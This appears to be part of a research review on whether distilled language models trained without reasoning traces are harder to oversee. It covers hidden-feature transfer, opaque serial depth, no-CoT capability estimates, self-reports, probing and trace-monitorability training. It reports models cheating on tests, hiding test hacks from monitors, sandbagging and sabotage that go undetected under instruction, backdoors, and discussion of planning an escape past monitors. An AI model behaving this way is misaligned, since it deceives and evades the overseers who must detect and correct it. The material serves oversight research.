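### Readable content and hidden features

The same kind of tendency can reach students by different routes. Cheating passed through visible code in *Countdown-Code* and through lists of numbers in the chess experiment. Whether a tendency can reach a student with a different base model is a better clue to its route than the kind of tendency it is. The Countdown students were Qwen and Llama models learning from o4-mini, so the cheating almost certainly reached them through the readable content of the records. The effect of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts about passing tests also seems to come mainly from readable content, because other OpenAI models were affected, though GPT-4o-mini may have picked up hidden features as well. The owl preference and the letter-counting skill did not reach students with a different base model, which suggests that they passed through statistical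 features only a closely related model can use.

Deleting the trace removes any stated intention to cheat, but leaves any cheating or hidden signal in the answer. Deletion is therefore most promising when the answers are sound, the bad reasoning is confined to the trace, and the student comes from a different model family than the teacher. It is less promising when a developer fine-tunes a model on its own outputs, as some do to preserve its traces, because the student and teacher are then the same model. Deletion might weaken the hidden signal by shortening the text that carries it, but nobody seems to have tested this by training students on the same filtered maths records with and without their traces.

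## Overseeing a student that writes no reasoning

If a student has stopped writing reasoning traces, or never learned to, an overseer can still examine its outputs, its answers to questions about itself, and its internal activations. The worry is that the student may still reason its way to an answer, perhaps with bad motives, inside the network where nobody can read it. The usual reply is that a network can do only a limited amount of step-by-step reasoning without writing anything down, so a student that writes no trace can do less hidden reasoning.

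### What a monitor can see in the output

An overseer who sees only a student's outputs can catch a fault that is visible in them, as when Khalifa and colleagues' students rewrote the test file to cheat. But if a good reason and a bad one would produce the same output, as with the refusal to falsify a performance report, the overseer can't tell which one the student acted on.

Two tests suggest how much less sabotage a monitor can catch when it can't see an agent's reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on tasks it had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT). In two of these tests, Astra monitored records of AI agents at work for sabotage. With its threshold set to flag 1.5% of innocent records, it caught 54% of the sabotage when it saw only the agents' actions and 99% when it also saw their reasoning.

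That gap may not carry over to answer-only students. These agents could reason in writing, and a student that can't might be unable to carry out the same sabotage. Astra also had to give its verdict without reasoning, and a monitor allowed to reason first might detect more sabotage from the actions alone.

### How much reasoning fits between two tokens

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, passes text through a fixed stack of layers and then writes one token. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on an earlier result must happen in a later layer. The model can send the top layer's result back to the bottom only by writing a token and reading it. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through text.

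Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable point and the next. Each operation can combine only two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds (two pairs, then the two sums), and adding *n* numbers takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n*. For a transformer, the depth grows as

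$$O\big(L(\log T+\log D)\big)$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens in the text and *D* the number of values in each activation. If the model fed its internal state back into itself instead of writing tokens, the depth would also be multiplied by the number of reasoning steps, because nothing readable would come between them.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. Lengthening the text from about 1,000 tokens to 131,000 adds only 140 to the larger model's depth.

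Deleting traces from the training data doesn't raise this limit. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of the measure that depends on a model's architecture, training recipe and deployment, and that ordinary distillation leaves unchanged. Gradually removing the steps, as Deng and colleagues did, doesn't raise the limit either, because the multiplication student fits more of the calculation into the same layers. So a full-trace student and an answer-only student with the same architecture have the same limit per token. The full-trace student can exceed it by writing out steps, but that leaves text an overseer can read.

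Distillation could still matter when the teacher is much deeper than the student. Sheffield and colleagues warn that such a teacher might pass on skills the student couldn't have learned alone, such as hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. They suggest that companies disclose when they distil from such teachers.

A student can do plenty of unwritten reasoning within a depth of several thousand operations, and many of the behaviors that worry an overseer need very little. A student that recommends one brand of laptop because its teacher did doesn't need to plan. Depth should matter most for planning. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, widely believed conjectures imply that low-depth circuits can't solve a standard class of planning problems. The reply is therefore more reassuring about elaborate schemes than about biases.

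A student that writes no reasoning trace can still make many passes through its layers. A 300-token answer takes 300 passes, and an agent on a long task takes far more. The agent can also store an intermediate result in a variable or a file and use it later. An overseer can read all this text, but the text may not explain what each part is for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of readable points, which show a snapshot of a computation but not the method behind it.

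### What current models can do without a trace

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition maths problems. The model solved 45% when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% when it could use up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. With the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the problem, it solved 51% while still answering immediately, and repeating the problem five times worked equally well. The extra tokens added no information or depth, so the model must have used the additional positions to do more work in parallel.

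Astra is the newest model measured this way, and it did much better. It solved 77% of 897 competition problems, apparently from nearly the same set, and about 12 percentage points more when given 500 filler numbers. It also followed chains of ten lookups without an error. But it solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are similar to sudoku but involve arithmetic, so its ability without a reasoning trace varies widely between tasks.

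*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* summarizes these results as a time horizon, which is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best estimate is 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using only maths tasks.

That guess depends heavily on an assumption about long tasks. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. Fitting a curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which brought the estimate down to 19 minutes. With only three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate was 43 minutes. The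 length of task that Astra completes 80% of the time is less sensitive to the assumption: one minute without the imaginary benchmarks and a minute and a half with them.

Astra may also reach a 30-minute horizon without being able to plan silently for 30 minutes, either by recalling a fact that a person would have to work out or by trying many possibilities in parallel. Readers of the study disagreed about what the figure means for oversight. One argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help. Another thought an hour is too short to plan a real escape past good monitors, but found the trend extremely concerning.

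OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports related problems in Astra's written reasoning. Astra controls its reasoning trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in the traces, and infers that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra better aligned than Sol overall, but concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

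Astra's depth doesn't seem to have grown nearly enough to explain all this. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and they think a two- or threefold increase over its immediate predecessors is possible. Depth limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out, but models may still be far from that limit. The argument that a student that writes no reasoning can do little hidden reasoning therefore gets weaker as models improve, even if their architecture stays the same.

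These measurements come from some of the largest models available, which learned to reason in writing and were then told not to. A small distilled student can presumably do much less without writing out its reasoning, but training on a narrow task can greatly improve its performance on that task, as it did for the GPT-2 student that learned nine-digit multiplication.

### Asking the student what it has learned

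A student trained only on answers can sometimes describe what those answers have in common. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on scattered clues, such as the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. With no clues in the prompt and no chain of thought, a trained model could identify the city as Paris. Models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition. But this ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden rule was complicated.

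Jan Betley and colleagues extended this to a model's own behaviour in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They trained models to choose the riskier of two options, using data that never described the choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. A model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure. Some models with a backdoor, which misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, could report that they had one, but they generally couldn't name the trigger when asked directly.

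None of this training data contained reasoning, so removing traces doesn't by itself prevent a student from reporting what it has learned. An auditor could ask the laptop student whether it favours any brand. But an auditor may not know which tendency to ask about, as the researchers did, and a student that has learned to deceive users may also deceive an auditor. These experiments didn't include students trained with traces, so they don't show whether traces would have made the reports more accurate.

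### Reverse-engineering a multiplication model

When a student writes no reasoning and its own reports aren't trustworthy, an auditor has to look inside the network. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) did this for two small transformers trained to multiply four-digit numbers. Each had two layers with four attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use. One was trained with Deng and colleagues' method of gradually removing the written steps, and it got 100% of the products right. The other was trained on answers alone and got about 1% right. A 12-layer model trained the same way did no better.

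The failed model still got about 81% of individual digits right. It learned the digits near both ends of the answer but never the middle ones, which depend on the most products. In 12 × 34 = 408, for example, the units digit needs only one product, 2 × 4 = 8. The tens digit needs two, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds digit needs one product plus the carry, 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. Each of these running values (8, 10 and 4) determines one digit and the carry to the next.

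Bai and colleagues used several methods to find out whether the models computed these values:

- They changed one digit of the question at a time and measured how the scores for each answer digit moved. In the successful model, answer digits responded to the question digits that they should depend on. In the failed one, the middle digits were missing some of these connections.
- They fitted linear probes, which try to predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. The probes recovered the running values much more accurately from the successful model.
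- They traced which tokens each attention head used. In the first layer, a head typically attends to one digit from each number and stores information about their product at that position. The second layer then collects the products it needs.
- They examined how the successful model represents the digits 0 to 9, and found that a combination of six simple wave patterns accounted for 99% of the variation in its final layer.

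The same six patterns accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's input representations, but with only ten digits to fit, six patterns would account for more than half the variation even in random numbers.

The researchers then tested their explanation by training a new two-layer model on answers alone, with an extra loss that made two of its attention heads predict the running values. It reached 99% accuracy, which is good evidence that the running values were what the failed model lacked. Its attention patterns were similar to those of the first successful model, but one head attended to all the necessary digits at once, so two models can give equally good answers and still work somewhat differently inside.

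*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) disputes Bai and colleagues' account of why transformers struggle with multiplication. It argues that multiplication seems to need connections between distant digits only because transformers read numbers as a single line of text. With the digits in a two-dimensional grid, each step is local and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This objection does not affect Bai and colleagues' description of the successful model.

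The experiment shows that researchers can partly recover reasoning that a model has stopped writing down. It doesn't show that answer-only training makes a model harder to audit, because the answer-only model never learned a correct method to find. Recovering a large student's reasoning would be much harder. Bai and colleagues already knew how multiplication works, could calculate the right running value for every probe, and studied the smallest model that could learn the task. Even so, they describe the result as partial and were unsure how the model obtains one of the products it needs. Nobody has a list of the intermediate values behind a laptop recommendation. An auditor could train a probe on known examples of brand bias, but only if they already suspected it.

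### Training a student to write more useful traces

A developer who doesn't want to depend on the student's internals could try to make its traces more useful after distillation. Traces sometimes become more useful without any special effort. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, both already trained on long traces, and rewarded only correct answers and format.

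Monitorability was measured with planted hints. The score is the share of answers influenced by the hints that a monitor caught from the traces, multiplied by the share of other answers that it correctly cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% scores 0.60, while one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25. The table shows the change in this score, averaged over both models.

| Training tasks | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
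|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, though the comparison exaggerates this because the first column uses the best score from the whole period. Adding a stage of instruction-following training after the other tasks also raised the best score, from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the DeepSeek model.

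Monitorability didn't reliably increase with ability, and on some tests one rose while the other fell. Xiong and colleagues link the gains in monitorability mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers depending more on the trace. Lewis-Lim and colleagues similarly found that consistency accounted for most of the change in their faithfulness score. A monitor can therefore become more accurate even if the trace is no better a record of how the model reached its answer.

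Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward useful traces directly. The model answers each question *n* times, and attempt *i* earns

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}p(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right]$$

where *x* is the question, *z*<sub>*i*</sub> the trace, *o*<sub>*i*</sub> the output and |*o*<sub>*i*</sub>| its length in tokens. Suppose there are two attempts, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. If the output is equally likely after both traces, the reward is zero, because the trace tells a reader nothing extra about it. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing which output follows a given trace, so that it can't easily earn the reward by inventing a private code.

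Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, then applied their method. On difficult science questions, it restored 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it restored only 24% of the lost monitorability. "Monitorability" here is a model's rating of how readable and complete each trace is, so the result doesn't show that a monitor would catch more misbehaviour.

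A second experiment did test that. It began with a Qwen2.5-7B model trained to pass visible programming tests while hiding from a monitor that its code was wrong. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Solutions that hack the tests | Correct solutions | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Reward only | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
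| Reward and penalty | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

With the reward and the penalty, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of solutions to about 17%, mostly because the model hacked less often. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

Anwar and colleagues also report that their method helped probes predict unsafe behaviour from a model's activations, so better traces may make those activations easier to use. But the method can't start from a student that always leaves its trace empty. Every attempt would have the same trace, so the two terms in the reward would cancel and the student would have nothing to learn from. A developer would first have to get the student to write reasoning again, perhaps with a few worked solutions, as Sheikh did.

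### The comparison that is missing

None of the experiments described so far tests whether auditors find hidden faults more easily in students trained with traces than in matched students trained without them. The claim that answer-only students are harder to oversee is therefore an inference, though a plausible one.

A direct test would use one reasoning model as the student and a teacher with a known hidden tendency, such as favouring a brand or cheating on tests. The teacher would write one set of responses with reasoning traces. One group of students would train on the full responses, another on the same responses with the traces deleted, and a third with the traces masked. The researchers would give the answer the same weight in every group's loss, train several students per group, and compare students with similar accuracy and an equally strong tendency. To measure false alarms, they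 would also train students in the same three ways on responses from a teacher without the tendency.

Auditors who didn't know how each student was trained would then get a fixed amount of time to look for a fault. Some would see only outputs, while others could also question the student, examine its activations or read any trace it wrote. The main result would be the share of faults found at a given rate of false alarms. Auditors should also examine every student with its reasoning mode off. If the full-trace students were still easier to audit, training on full traces would have made their answers or internals more revealing. If not, their advantage would have come from having a trace to read.
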